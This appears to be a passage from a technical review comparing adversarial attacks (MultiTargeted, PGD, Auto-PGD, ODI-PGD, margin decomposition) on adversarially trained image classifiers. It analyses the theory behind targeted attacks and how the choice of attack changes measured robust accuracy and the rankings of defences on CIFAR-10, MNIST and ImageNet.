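### The theorem and its proof

Gowal and colleagues prove a general version of the example. They assume that the network is linear throughout $S(x)$, so that its logits are $Wx' + b$ for fixed $W$ and $b$, and that $S(x)$ is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under these assumptions, MT finds the worst allowed perturbation within $C-1$ restarts, where $C$ is the number of classes, which means nine restarts for CIFAR-10.

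The first step of the argument is to swap two maxima:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \max_{t \ne y} \,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \,(z_t - z_y)$$

The left side is the highest margin in the allowed range, and the right side is the largest of the highest margins for each class taken separately. The two are equal for any network, so attacking one class at a time loses nothing in principle.

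The second step depends on linearity because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. On a convex set it therefore has no local peak below its highest value, and a run from any start can reach that value. The margin loss is the maximum of nine linear functions, so it is convex and can have separate peaks of different heights in different corners of the range, like the two ends of the V. Cross-entropy is also convex here and has the same problem.

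In a lecture on linear classifiers, Chan (2020) explains that the inputs assigned to one target class form a convex region, but the combined region for all classes except the true one is not convex. Chan concludes that a targeted attack is easier to analyse than an untargeted one.

The allowed range on CIFAR-10 is a box, so the convexity assumption holds, but linearity is doubtful. The theorem also needs some small corrections. It implicitly assumes that each run has enough steps to reach the maximum. With sign steps on a linear network, the steps must add up to at least 16 units, the full width of the range. The first version of the theorem states that MT is "stronger" than PGD, but the proof shows only that it is at least as strong, since both always succeed when every class is reachable.

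Gowal and colleagues are less rigorous when they extend the argument to deep networks. They reason that the guarantee still holds if the set of all logit vectors the network can produce from $S(x)$ is convex, but convexity isn't enough. With two classes, for example, one logit could be fixed at zero while the other rises and falls several times across the input range. The possible logit vectors then form a straight segment, which is convex, but the logit difference has several peaks and a run can stop on a low one. The theorem needs the logit differences to have no such low peaks. Linearity guarantees this, and so does a weaker condition on a box-shaped input range, where each difference always rises or always falls as each input value increases.

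### What fails when the network is not linear

If a single logit difference has several peaks, even a run towards the right class can fail, and that class may need many restarts. MT then pays a price for spreading its restarts over nine classes. Let $p$ be the chance that one PGD run breaks a given image and $q_t$ the chance that one MT run towards class $t$ does. With $N$ restarts in total, the chances of failure are

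$$\text{PGD: } (1-p)^N \qquad\qquad \text{MT: } \prod_{t \ne y} (1-q_t)^{N/9}$$

When all these chances are small, MT does better if the average of the nine $q_t$ exceeds $p$. If runs towards only one class can succeed, the $q_t$ for that class must exceed $9p$ for MT to do better.

Suppose each PGD restart breaks the image with probability $p = 0.001$. PGD with 180 restarts then breaks it about 16% of the time. MT makes 20 runs at the one reachable class. If each of those runs succeeds with probability 0.05, MT breaks the image 64% of the time. If the probability is only 0.005, still five times PGD's, MT breaks it just under 10% of the time and PGD is the better attack.

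Gowal and colleagues kept a linear classifier with three classes and two input values but made the allowed set non-convex. In one example they drew, the margin loss led to the worst perturbation from a larger area of starting points than MT did. When they shifted the input slightly, MT had the larger area.

Sometimes the choice of class can't help. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one input value and two classes, so MT and margin-loss PGD are the same attack. The input may move by up to 2 in either direction. At the starting point, moving right lowers the true logit and moving left raises the wrong one. The true logit has the steeper slope, so the attack goes right and stops at +2, where the prediction is still correct, although moving to −2 would have made it wrong.

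To fix this, they maximise only one of the two terms during the first part of a run, alternating terms between restarts, and then switch to the full margin loss. They also built a version that targets one class after another, because the two problems can occur together.

### The counter-evidence from MNIST

MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Like CIFAR-10, it has ten classes and 10,000 test images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a public challenge on it like the one for CIFAR-10. The challenge used an adversarially trained network and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD reduced this network's accuracy more than MultiTargeted did.

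With 1.8 million gradient evaluations per image for each attack, PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MT reduced it to 88.43%, a difference of 22 images. PGD+MT reduced it to 88.36% with slightly more compute. When Gowal and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeded, accuracy was 88.18%, so MT and PGD+MT together broke only three images that PGD had not.

They also compared the attacks on two MNIST networks of their own, both adversarially trained. One was the same size as the challenge network and the other much smaller. All runs had 1,000 steps:

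| MNIST network | PGD, 180 restarts | MT, 20 per class | MT, 180 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge network | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The first two attacks have equal budgets, and the third has nine times as much compute. On the two larger networks, MT needed the extra compute to roughly match PGD. On the smaller network, MT was 0.57 points ahead of PGD at equal compute. Gowal and colleagues attribute this lead to the smaller network's more linear behaviour, but that network is also far less robust than the others, and results from one such network aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

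Restarts appear to matter a great deal on MNIST, based on the challenge leaderboard. With 100 steps on cross-entropy, 50 restarts lowered accuracy from 92.52% to 89.62%, as expected if the loss has many separate peaks. Madry and colleagues also list Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, at 88.25%, which beat the MultiTargeted entry of 88.36%. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a common warning sign of gradient masking. The best entry, from August 2021, reached 88.00%, so even the tuned PGD score counted at least 21 images as robust that another attack could break.

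Samarth Gupta submitted an attack based on a logit difference to this leaderboard in May 2018, 15 months before the MultiTargeted submission. It used the logit difference for an "optimally chosen target label" and reached 88.85%.

### How close to linear are CIFAR-10 networks?

Gowal and colleagues explain the opposite results on the two datasets by measuring how much the gradients change direction inside the allowed range. Around each of ten test images, they picked 100 random points, computed the gradient of every logit at each point, and collected the gradients in a matrix. The singular values of such a matrix show how widely the gradients' directions vary. Only the first is non-zero if all the gradients lie along one line, while the values shrink slowly if the gradients point in many different directions.

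The values fell faster for the three CIFAR-10 networks than for the MNIST networks, and among the MNIST networks, fastest for the small one on which MT had done better. This ordering fits the hypothesis that MT does better on networks that are closer to linear. The perturbation limit is one likely reason for the difference between the datasets. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so a network can deviate much more from linear within it.

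The measurement is suggestive but rather indirect. Gowal and colleagues say that a network with a single non-zero singular value is linear, which isn't quite right. The gradients could all lie along one line and still change in length or even reverse, as they would for a logit that rises and falls in waves and so has many peaks. Ten images is also a very small sample. PGD and MT disagree on only about one CIFAR-10 image in 200 on the challenge networks, so the sample probably contains none of the images on which they disagree.

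Other work supports the general claim that adversarial training makes networks more linear. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around an image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tests linearity by taking two random points near an image and comparing the loss at a point between them with the value a straight line would predict. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average error was about two orders of magnitude lower for robustly trained networks than for an ordinary one.

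A network may look more linear at random points than it is along the path of an attack. Melamed and colleagues moved away from test images in small steps and tracked how much the gradient changed, using robust networks for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. When they moved in the direction of the gradient, it also changed little at each step, but the total change was much larger. The logits also looked less linear for an image that AutoAttack, the standard set of test attacks, had failed to break. Melamed and colleagues suspect that linearity breaks down on images that are hard to attack. If so, the theorem's assumption is least likely to hold on the images where the choice of attack matters most.

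Uesato and colleagues provide some more direct evidence by plotting the loss around four CIFAR-10 images that MT broke and PGD did not. The surfaces were fairly smooth, and a large part of the allowed range sloped away from the adversarial examples, much as in the steeper one-dimensional example.

They also found that, on randomly selected images, PGD's final loss was almost the same from one restart to the next, which they took as a sign that PGD had come close to the worst perturbation. But the losses would also be similar if every restart had reached the same suboptimal local maximum. Among the images that only MT had broken, they singled out two whose final loss did vary between restarts.

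Random starts may keep leading to the same peak because they barely affect the network's output. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured the average distance between the logit vectors at different starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 network. The distance was 0.38 for ordinary random starts. It rose to 6.41 when they instead picked a random direction in logit space for each start and took two gradient steps to push the logits that way. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the increase came from the varied directions, not the extra steps.

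Starting from these points, PGD with the plain margin loss came within 0.03 points of the MT result on the MadryLab CIFAR-10 network. It used 3,000 gradient evaluations per image, compared with the 180,000 that Tashiro and colleagues count for MT. So pushing the logits in varied directions at the start can find adversarial examples that ordinary restarts miss, even if the attack doesn't hold the target class fixed.

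Holding a class fixed does seem to help in searches without gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) points out that the margin loss uses whichever wrong class is leading at each step. The paper's black-box attack explores for a while and then locks on to one class. This closed nearly all of the gap between an untargeted attack and one given the best target in advance. The locked class was often not the best one, but any class the attack could reach was good enough.

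## How large the gap is on the two challenge models

With equal compute, MultiTargeted reduces adversarial accuracy more than PGD with random restarts does, by 0.46 percentage points on the MadryLab network and 0.63 points on the TRADES network. These gaps equal 46 and 63 of the 10,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues measured them with up to 180,000 gradient evaluations per image, after tuning PGD separately for each network.

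The gaps are much larger between the best MultiTargeted scores and the PGD entries on the public leaderboards, at 1.18 points for MadryLab and 3.36 for TRADES. But both PGD entries used far less compute, and the TRADES entry also had poorly chosen settings, so most of the extra gap is not due to MultiTargeted's use of target classes.

### The MadryLab network

This network labels 87.14% of the unaltered test images correctly. The first two scores below come from Madry and colleagues' leaderboard as of August 2018. Gowal and colleagues ran the other attacks. The gradient evaluation counts are maximums.

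| Attack | Steps × restarts | Gradient evaluations per image | Adversarial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD on cross-entropy, no restarts | 20 × 1 | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.18% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MT | 1,000 × 20 for each of 9 classes | 180,000 | 44.05% |
| PGD+MT | 1,000 × 20 for each of 10 losses | 200,000 | 44.03% |

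Accuracy falls by 1.18 points, from the leaderboard's 45.21% to the final 44.03%. Tuning and extra compute for ordinary PGD account for 0.70 points, attacking one class at a time for 0.46, and adding the margin loss for 0.02. Of the 0.70, only 0.03 comes from tuning at the leaderboard entry's own budget, and the other 0.67 comes from raising that budget from 200 gradient evaluations to 180,000. Quoting 1.18 points as the advantage of MT compares attacks whose budgets differ by a factor of 1,000.

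The split depends on the order of the two changes, and here the extra compute comes first and the new loss second. With a budget of only 200 gradient evaluations, MT might gain more than 0.46 points, because PGD would have missed more images. It might also gain less, because each of the nine classes would get a single run of about 22 steps.

The 44.03% score belongs to PGD+MT, which had slightly more compute, but some comparisons list it as MT's own. The abstract of the MultiTargeted paper does so, and Tashiro and colleagues repeat it next to a budget of 1,000 steps and 180 restarts. The error amounts to only two images, but it raises the equal-compute gap from 0.46 to 0.48 points.

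The same network can look more robust under the weaker attacks on the leaderboard. Before the organisers released the weights, their best black-box attack left 63.39% accuracy. With the weights, a single FGSM step left 55.55% using cross-entropy and 54.92% using the margin loss. With 20 steps, cross-entropy was the stronger of the two, leaving 47.04% compared with 47.76% for the margin loss.

Two attacks more elaborate than PGD led the leaderboard before MT. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) optimises the distribution of altered images as a whole, so the change to one image depends on the others, whereas PGD alters each image independently. The new attack reduced accuracy to 44.71% in August 2018. Three days later Tianhang Zheng also submitted the PGD entry with ten restarts, whose 45.21% made the new attack look half a point stronger. Tuned PGD with 180,000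 gradient evaluations later brought accuracy 0.20 points below the new attack's result.

The next leader was FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, and the image counts as broken if that change is within the limit. FAB reached 44.51%, the same as tuned PGD at the large budget. A comparison with only the leaderboard's PGD entry would have shown FAB ahead by 0.70 points.

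### The TRADES network

The TRADES network labels 84.92% of the unaltered images correctly. The FGSM scores below come from a copy of its leaderboard in *TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization)*, a page in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. The rest are again from Gowal and colleagues.

| Attack | Steps × restarts | Gradient evaluations per image | Adversarial accuracy |
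| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-20 | 20 × 1 | 20 | 56.61% |
| FGSM-1,000 | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 56.43% |
| Tuned PGD | 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 53.70% |
| MT | 1,000 × 20 for each of 9 classes | 180,000 | 53.07% |
| PGD+MT | 1,000 × 20 for each of 10 losses | 200,000 | 53.07% |

(The 56.53% that Gowal and colleagues cite for FGSM-1,000 is probably a misprint, since Croce and Hein also give 56.43%.)

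Here the drop from the leaderboard's FGSM-1,000 to MT is 3.36 points, and it splits quite differently. Better settings and restarts account for 2.38 points with no extra compute. Another 0.35 points come from using 180 times as much compute, and 0.63 from attacking one class at a time. Adding the margin loss to MT did not change the score.

On the leaderboard, increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 fooled the network on only 18 more images. An evaluator could easily have concluded that the attack had converged and that the network's true adversarial accuracy was about 56%.

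The full leaderboard ranges even more widely. LBFGSAttack left 81.58% accuracy and the Euclidean version of DeepFool left 81.55%, while other attacks have reduced the same network's accuracy to below 53%. The version of DeepFool designed for the kind of perturbation limit the leaderboard uses left 61.38%, so the Euclidean version probably does badly largely because it minimises the wrong distance.

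The choice of attack also affects how far apart the two networks appear to be. The TRADES network leads by 11.22 points when it is evaluated with FGSM-1,000 and the MadryLab network is evaluated with PGD with ten restarts. Its lead is 9.19 points when both are evaluated with tuned PGD at 180,000 gradient evaluations, and 9.02 with MT. It stays well ahead, but about two points of its apparent lead came from using a weaker attack on it. A small part of the remaining lead may come from its slightly smaller perturbation limit.

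### Why tuning helped one network so much more

Tuning at a fixed budget gained 2.38 points on the TRADES network and 0.03 on the MadryLab one. The surrogate loss is a likely reason for the difference. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on both networks with different losses. The losses included cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the margin loss divided by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits. They also ran a version of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time, as MT does. Each run had 100 steps.

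| Auto-PGD loss | Runs | Gradient evaluations per image | MadryLab network | TRADES network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 44.75% | 55.28% |
| DLR, untargeted | 5 | 500 | 46.03% | 54.04% |
| DLR, one class at a time | 9 | 900 | 44.28% | 53.10% |

On the MadryLab network, the cross-entropy attack left adversarial accuracy 1.28 points lower than the untargeted DLR attack did, with a fifth of the compute. On the TRADES network, it left accuracy 1.24 points higher. The leaderboard attacks on both networks used cross-entropy, so the MadryLab entry already had the stronger loss and there was little for tuning to improve. The TRADES entry had the weaker loss, and changing it could explain about half of the 2.38-point gap. This estimate is rough because the untargeted DLR attack also had five times as much compute.

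The ordinary PGD baseline of Tashiro and colleagues fits the same pattern. On the MadryLab network, their attack used the margin loss with 20 steps and 20 restarts and reduced accuracy to 46.06%. The leaderboard's cross-entropy attack reduced it further, to 45.21%, with half as many restarts. An evaluator who used one loss for both networks would have overestimated the adversarial accuracy of one of them by about a percentage point.

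These runs also give a second estimate of how much targeting lowers adversarial accuracy. Compared with the better untargeted loss on each network, targeted DLR lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on the MadryLab network and 0.94 on the TRADES network. These figures can't replace the 0.46 and 0.63 from the controlled comparison because the budgets are unequal, but they are of similar size despite the different attack and settings. With untargeted DLR as the baseline, the gap on the MadryLab network would have been 1.75 points, mostly because untargeted DLR was the weaker untargeted loss there.

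FAB also did better when it targeted one class at a time. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs with nine runs that each targeted a different class. Accuracy fell from 45.41% to 44.75% on the MadryLab network and from 53.79% to 53.45% on the TRADES network. Some of this gain again comes from the extra runs. But FAB doesn't work by raising a surrogate loss, so the benefit of targeting isn't limited to PGD.

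### Whether the attacks break the same images

Two attacks can have similar scores and still break different images. If PGD had broken 200 images that MT missed and MT had broken 246 that PGD missed, the gap would also be 46 images, but an evaluator would need both attacks. To check for this, Gowal and colleagues counted an image as broken if PGD, MT or PGD+MT succeeded on it. The combined accuracy was 44.03% on the MadryLab network and 53.05% on the TRADES network.

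MT alone had left adversarial accuracy at 44.05% and 53.07%, so on each network the other two attacks together broke only two images that MT had missed. PGD can therefore have broken at most two that MT didn't. Since MT broke 46 more images than PGD in total on the MadryLab network, it must have broken between 46 and 48 that PGD missed. The range on the TRADES network is 63 to 65. An evaluator who has already run MT at this budget gains almost nothing by adding PGD.

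On the MadryLab network, the combined accuracy equals that of PGD+MT, so neither PGD nor MT broke any image that PGD+MT missed. On the TRADES network, PGD+MT missed two images that PGD or MT broke. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting points. When Tashiro and colleagues repeated their attacks on the MadryLab network three times, the scores varied by 0.01 or 0.02 points. The 0.02 points credited to the margin loss could therefore be chance, but the 0.46 points credited to targeting are more than 20 times the variation between trials.

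All three attacks may still have missed the same other vulnerable images, because they use similar gradients and random starts, and two of them share most of their loss functions.

### Whether more restarts would close the gap

PGD had 180 restarts in these comparisons, and a few hundred more would probably not let it catch up with MT. Gowal and colleagues saw PGD stagnate as they added restarts on four CIFAR-10 networks, including the TRADES one. Using 200-step runs, they increased the number of MT's target classes from one to nine and gave PGD the same total number of restarts, from 20 up to 180. On three of the four networks, MT was already well ahead when it attacked only the two highest-scoring wrong classes. On the MadryLab network, it needed more classes.

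They also found that MT with a single restart per class was more effective than PGD with hundreds of restarts. At 200 steps per run, MT's nine runs take 1,800 gradient evaluations, while 180 PGD restarts take 36,000.

The MadryLab network in this experiment was "adv_trained", so its scores can't be subtracted from those in the table above, which are for "secret". The stagnation is still relevant to "secret", because Gowal and colleagues saw it on all four networks they tested.

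The scores allow a rough estimate of how much compute PGD would need to match MT. On the MadryLab network, increasing PGD's budget from 200 to 180,000 gradient evaluations broke 67 more images, or about seven per doubling of compute. At that rate, PGD would need about 100 times its largest budget to close its 46-image gap with MT. On the TRADES network, increasing the budget from 1,000 to 180,000 broke 35 more images, or fewer than five per doubling, so closing the 63-image gap would take more than 10,000 times the largest budget. These estimates probably understate the compute PGD would need, because the images that remain after many restarts are usually the hardest to break. The estimates also don't separate the effect of longer runs from that of more restarts.

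Some attacks that used much less compute than PGD reached lower adversarial accuracy, which is stronger evidence that compute wasn't PGD's main limitation. The targeted version of Auto-PGD used 900 gradient evaluations per image, 1/200 as many as PGD, and lowered accuracy by a further 0.23 points on the MadryLab network and 0.60 on the TRADES network. It differs from ordinary PGD in its step-size rule as well as its targets, so the improvement can't be attributed to targeting alone.

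Tashiro and colleagues needed even less compute on the MadryLab network. Their attack, ODI-PGD, varies the logits at the starting points. It reduced adversarial accuracy to 44.45% with 20 restarts of 20 steps, including the two steps used to find each starting point. Ordinary PGD with the same 400 gradient evaluations reduced it to 46.06%, and Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD reached 44.51% with 180,000. Varying the starting points therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than tuning PGD and using 450 times as many evaluations.

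### What later attacks added

Later attacks lowered the scores only slightly further. On the MadryLab network, the tuned ODI-PGD of Tashiro and colleagues, with 150 steps and 20 restarts, reduced accuracy to an average of 44.00% over three trials, which is three fewer correctly classified images than under PGD+MT.

On the TRADES leaderboard, MT's 53.07% dates from October 2019. The copy kept by Ecosyste.ms lists these stronger entries:

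- ODI-PGD reached 53.01% in February 2020.
- EWR-PGD, another variant of PGD, reached 52.95% in September 2020 and 52.92% with a second entry in December.
- CAA, or composite adversarial attack, which runs several attacks in sequence, reached 52.94% in December 2020.

The best of these broke 15 more images than MT after 14 months of further submissions, while MT had broken 63 more than PGD at equal compute. Newer attacks aren't necessarily stronger. The most recent entry on the list, from August 2021, left adversarial accuracy at 53.85% and was weaker than both MT and PGD with ample compute.

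AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, reduced accuracy to 44.04% on the MadryLab network and 53.08% on the TRADES network, each within one image of MT's score. Its targeted Auto-PGD component alone reduced accuracy to 44.28% and 53.10%. The other three components broke 24 more images on the MadryLab network but only two more on the TRADES network. Croce and Hein report that Square Attack, the component that uses no gradients, left accuracy at 53.10% and 59.43%, far higher than the other components did.

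RobustBench still lists AutoAttack's 44.04% and 53.08% as the "best known" accuracies of the two networks. The lowest scores above are 44.00% and 52.92%, so the listed accuracies are too high by about 4 and 16 images respectively. These differences are too small to affect a comparison between the two networks, which are nine points apart, but they could matter for two defences separated by a tenth of a point.

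The lowest known scores also give a minimum for how much each attack overestimates true robust accuracy. On the MadryLab network, that minimum is 0.51 points for tuned PGD at its largest budget and 0.05 points for MT. On the TRADES network, it is 0.78 points for PGD and 0.15 points for MT. MT therefore removed most of the known overestimate in PGD's scores.

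## How the gap changes from one defence to another

On the two challenge networks, MultiTargeted lowered adversarial accuracy by about half a percentage point more than tuned PGD did. On other CIFAR-10 defences the difference has ranged from under one point to 26, though the two attacks did not always use equal compute. An evaluator therefore can't correct a published PGD score by subtracting half a point.

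### A network trained with unlabelled images

Uesato and colleagues asked whether adversarial training needs a human label for every image. They used an ordinary classifier to select the 200,000 images that best matched the ten classes from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They trained their strongest network, which has 106 layers, on these images and the CIFAR-10 training set. It labels 86.46% of the unaltered test images correctly.

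| Attack | Steps × restarts | Gradient evaluations per image | Adversarial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-20 | 20 × 1 | 20 | 63.65% |
| PGD on the margin loss | 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 61.10% |
| MT | 200 × 20 for each of 9 classes | 36,000 | 56.30% |

The gap between PGD and MT is 4.80 points, or 480 images, about ten times the gap on the MadryLab network. Little of it is explained by MT using nine times as much compute as PGD, since PGD did slightly worse with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps than with 20 restarts of 200 steps.

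That result also gives a rough idea of how hard the 480 images are for PGD. If a single PGD run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each image, a thousand restarts would break about 63% of them, and accuracy would fall by three points. Accuracy didn't fall at all, so the chance for a typical image must be well below 1 in 1,000, unless halving the number of steps made each run much weaker.

The usual checks for gradient masking showed no sign of it. The gradient-free attack SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving 64.9% accuracy compared with 61.10%, and on most images the two attacks reached similar values of the margin loss. Someone who had seen only these results would have had little reason to doubt the PGD figure.

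### What happens to a lead

When an evaluator switches from PGD to MT, one defence's lead over another changes by the difference between their two gaps:

$$\mathrm{lead}_{\mathrm{PGD}} - \mathrm{lead}_{\mathrm{MT}} = \mathrm{gap}_1 - \mathrm{gap}_2$$

Measured against Gowal and colleagues' equal-budget scores for TRADES, the network trained on unlabelled images leads by 7.40 points under PGD (61.10% against 53.70%) but by less than half as much, 3.23 points, under MT (56.30% against 53.07%).

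These two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable. The TRADES scores use a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255, and the PGD attack on that network used 45 times as much compute and was tuned more carefully. When Uesato and colleagues ran MT on the TRADES network themselves, they got 52.58%, which makes the lead 3.72 points.

Ma and colleagues later attacked both networks at 8/255 with the same settings. The network trained on unlabelled images led the TRADES network by 5.98 points under PGD and 3.89 under MT, so its lead shrank by about two points instead of four. Their PGD was less well tuned and overestimated the TRADES network's adversarial accuracy too, which hid part of the difference between the two networks' overestimates. The network trained on unlabelled images stays ahead in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the attack.

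The lead of TRADES over the MadryLab network barely changed, from 9.19 points under PGD to 9.02 under MT, because their gaps are similar, at 0.63 and 0.46 points. A weak attack can still give a fair comparison if it overestimates both defences by the same amount, but nobody knows in advance whether it will.

Smaller networks from the unlabelled-data experiments lost more. The networks below all share the TRADES network's architecture, and the last two columns show their lead over it.

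| Extra unlabelled images | FGSM-20 | MT | Lead under FGSM-20 | Lead under MT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (TRADES) | 57.11% | 52.58% | | |
| 100,000 | 59.41% | 52.64% | +2.30 | +0.06 |
| 200,000 | 62.18% | 53.35% | +5.07 | +0.77 |
| 500,000 | 58.04% | 48.99% | +0.93 | −3.59 |

With 100,000 extra images, an improvement of 2.30 points under FGSM-20 shrinks to six test images under MultiTargeted. With 500,000, the ranking reverses. FGSM-20 is a single short run, so these changes reflect the extra steps and restarts as well as the targeting. But many defence papers of the time reported little beyond FGSM-20, so a reader would have taken the fourth column as the size of the improvement.

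A weak attack can also understate an improvement. Increasing the depth from 34 layers to 106, with the same 200,000 extra images, raised accuracy by 1.47 points under FGSM-20 and by 2.95 points under MT. The gap between the two attacks was therefore smaller for the deeper network.

### Networks that looked equal, and networks that looked different

Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network using the TRADES learning-rate schedule. They found it as robust as the TRADES network under regular PGD, and they make this claim only for PGD. They plot the MT results without giving exact figures, but Uesato and colleagues give exact figures for a network they trained in much the same way. That network's adversarial accuracy was 4.18 points below the TRADES network's under FGSM-20 and 5.48 points below it under MT.

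Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks that Xie and colleagues had trained against attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes. One was a standard 152-layer network, and the other had extra "denoising" blocks to clean up its internal features. The attacks used a perturbation limit of 16/255 on the first 1,000 test images. The denoising network had higher adversarial accuracy under ordinary PGD, but the two networks had about the same accuracy under MT with the same compute.

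Their explanation is that the denoising network has fewer reachable classes. Suppose that, for a given image, 100 of the 999 wrong classes are reachable on the standard network and 10 on the denoising network. Even a perfect attack on a random target then succeeds about 10% of the time on the standard network and 1% on the denoising network, where PGD is also more likely to get stuck. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can still fool both networks on that image.

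The denoising blocks may therefore still help against an attacker who needs one particular label, and Gowal and colleagues say that their result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Xie and colleagues. The explanation fits the experiments with random linear classifiers, but it remains an inference because Gowal and colleagues didn't count the reachable classes on either ImageNet network. A sample of 1,000 images also can't rule out a small real difference.

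### Imbalanced gradients

PGD can also fail when one of the two parts of the margin loss, the wrong-class logit or the true-class logit, has a much larger gradient than the other and leads the attack the wrong way. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients, and their two-class example showed that choosing a target class doesn't remove the problem.

To measure the imbalance, they look only at input values where the two parts pull in opposite directions. They divide these into a set $S_1$, where the wrong-class part is larger, and a set $S_2$, where the true-class part is larger. They then add up the size of the combined gradient over each set and take the ratio:

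$$r_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} \left| \frac{\partial (z_{\max} - z_y)}{\partial x_i} \right|, \qquad \mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit, and a ratio of 1 means the two sides balance. Several published defences had much higher ratios than a standard adversarially trained network. On four of them, 20 steps of PGD that raised only $z_{\max}$, ignoring the true class, succeeded on more images than PGD on the full margin loss. On the standard adversarially trained network, the full loss worked better, as expected.

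The ratio is only a rough warning, because it describes the starting image and can change during an attack. One defence with a fairly high ratio was more robust than others with lower ratios.

Their remedy, the margin decomposition (MD) attack, raises one part of the loss alone before switching to the full margin. The first phase takes 20 of the 100 steps in a run. Each phase starts with a very large step size, 16 on the 0–255 scale, and gradually shrinks it to zero. The MD-MT version targets one class at a time.

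Ma and colleagues ran these attacks on 17 CIFAR-10 defences. The selection below shows adversarial accuracy under PGD, under each of the two changes separately, and under both together.

| Defence | PGD | MT | MD | MD-MT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.67% | 44.70% | 44.49% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.61% | 52.74% | 52.51% |
| MART | 55.84% | 51.00% | 51.50% | 50.91% |
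| Unlabelled data, 106 layers | 60.96% | 56.50% | 58.44% | 56.19% |
| Dynamic adversarial training | 51.40% | 43.01% | 44.94% | 42.91% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 43.37% | 42.16% | 36.72% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 48.40% | 39.91% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 57.51% | 39.39% | 37.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 66.30% | 45.07% | 37.54% |

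Across all 17 defences, the gap between PGD and MT ranges from 0.65 points for standard adversarial training to 25.98 for feature scattering, with a median of 3.38. Part of the gap comes from the attack settings, since PGD used a small fixed step and had 500 gradient evaluations per image, while MT had at least 900. The TRADES gap is 2.37 points here but was 0.63 with tuned PGD and equal budgets, so a gap of two or three points may mostly reflect poor tuning. Gaps of 8, 12 or 26 points are much harder to explain by tuning.

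Some pairs of defences change order when MT replaces PGD. MART, which gives extra weight in training to images the network gets wrong, leads TRADES by 0.86 points under PGD and trails it by 1.61 under MT. Dynamic adversarial training, which uses stronger attacks as training goes on, leads standard adversarial training by 6.08 points under PGD and trails it by 1.66 under MT.

The table also helps separate the two causes. On the network trained with unlabelled images, attacking one class at a time (MT) lowered accuracy by 4.46 points, while margin decomposition (MD) lowered it by 2.52. Adding MD to MT lowered it by only another 0.31 points, so most of that network's gap seems to come from the choice of class. On the adversarial interpolation network, MT lowered accuracy by 6.75 points and MD by 27.98. This network ranks first of the 17 under both PGD and MT, but thirteenth under MD-MT.

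MT can also badly overestimate a defence's robustness, in this case by at least 28.76 points. But Ma and colleagues may not have used the best settings for MT. They gave it a fixed step of 0.8 on the 0–255 scale, while the Adam schedule that Gowal and colleagues recommend starts at about 25. When Ma and colleagues varied the initial step of their own attack, they found that large early steps help against imbalanced gradients. They also ran the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size, and it brought the adversarial interpolation network down to 37.53% without any decomposition. Targeting one class at a time can therefore work on this defence, but not with small fixed steps on the plain logit difference.

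On 11 of the 17 defences, the same MT attack came within about 0.3 points of MD-MT. Those 11 include TRADES and most other variants of adversarial training, so MT estimates adversarial accuracy well on conventional defences, even with imperfect settings.

Restarts do little about imbalanced gradients, because a new starting point rarely helps if the dominant part of the gradient misdirects the attack across most of the allowed range. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy was still 70.70% on the adversarial interpolation network and 64.10% on the feature scattering network. The Margin Decomposition (MD) attack reduced accuracy on the feature scattering network to 42.16%, measured on the full test set.

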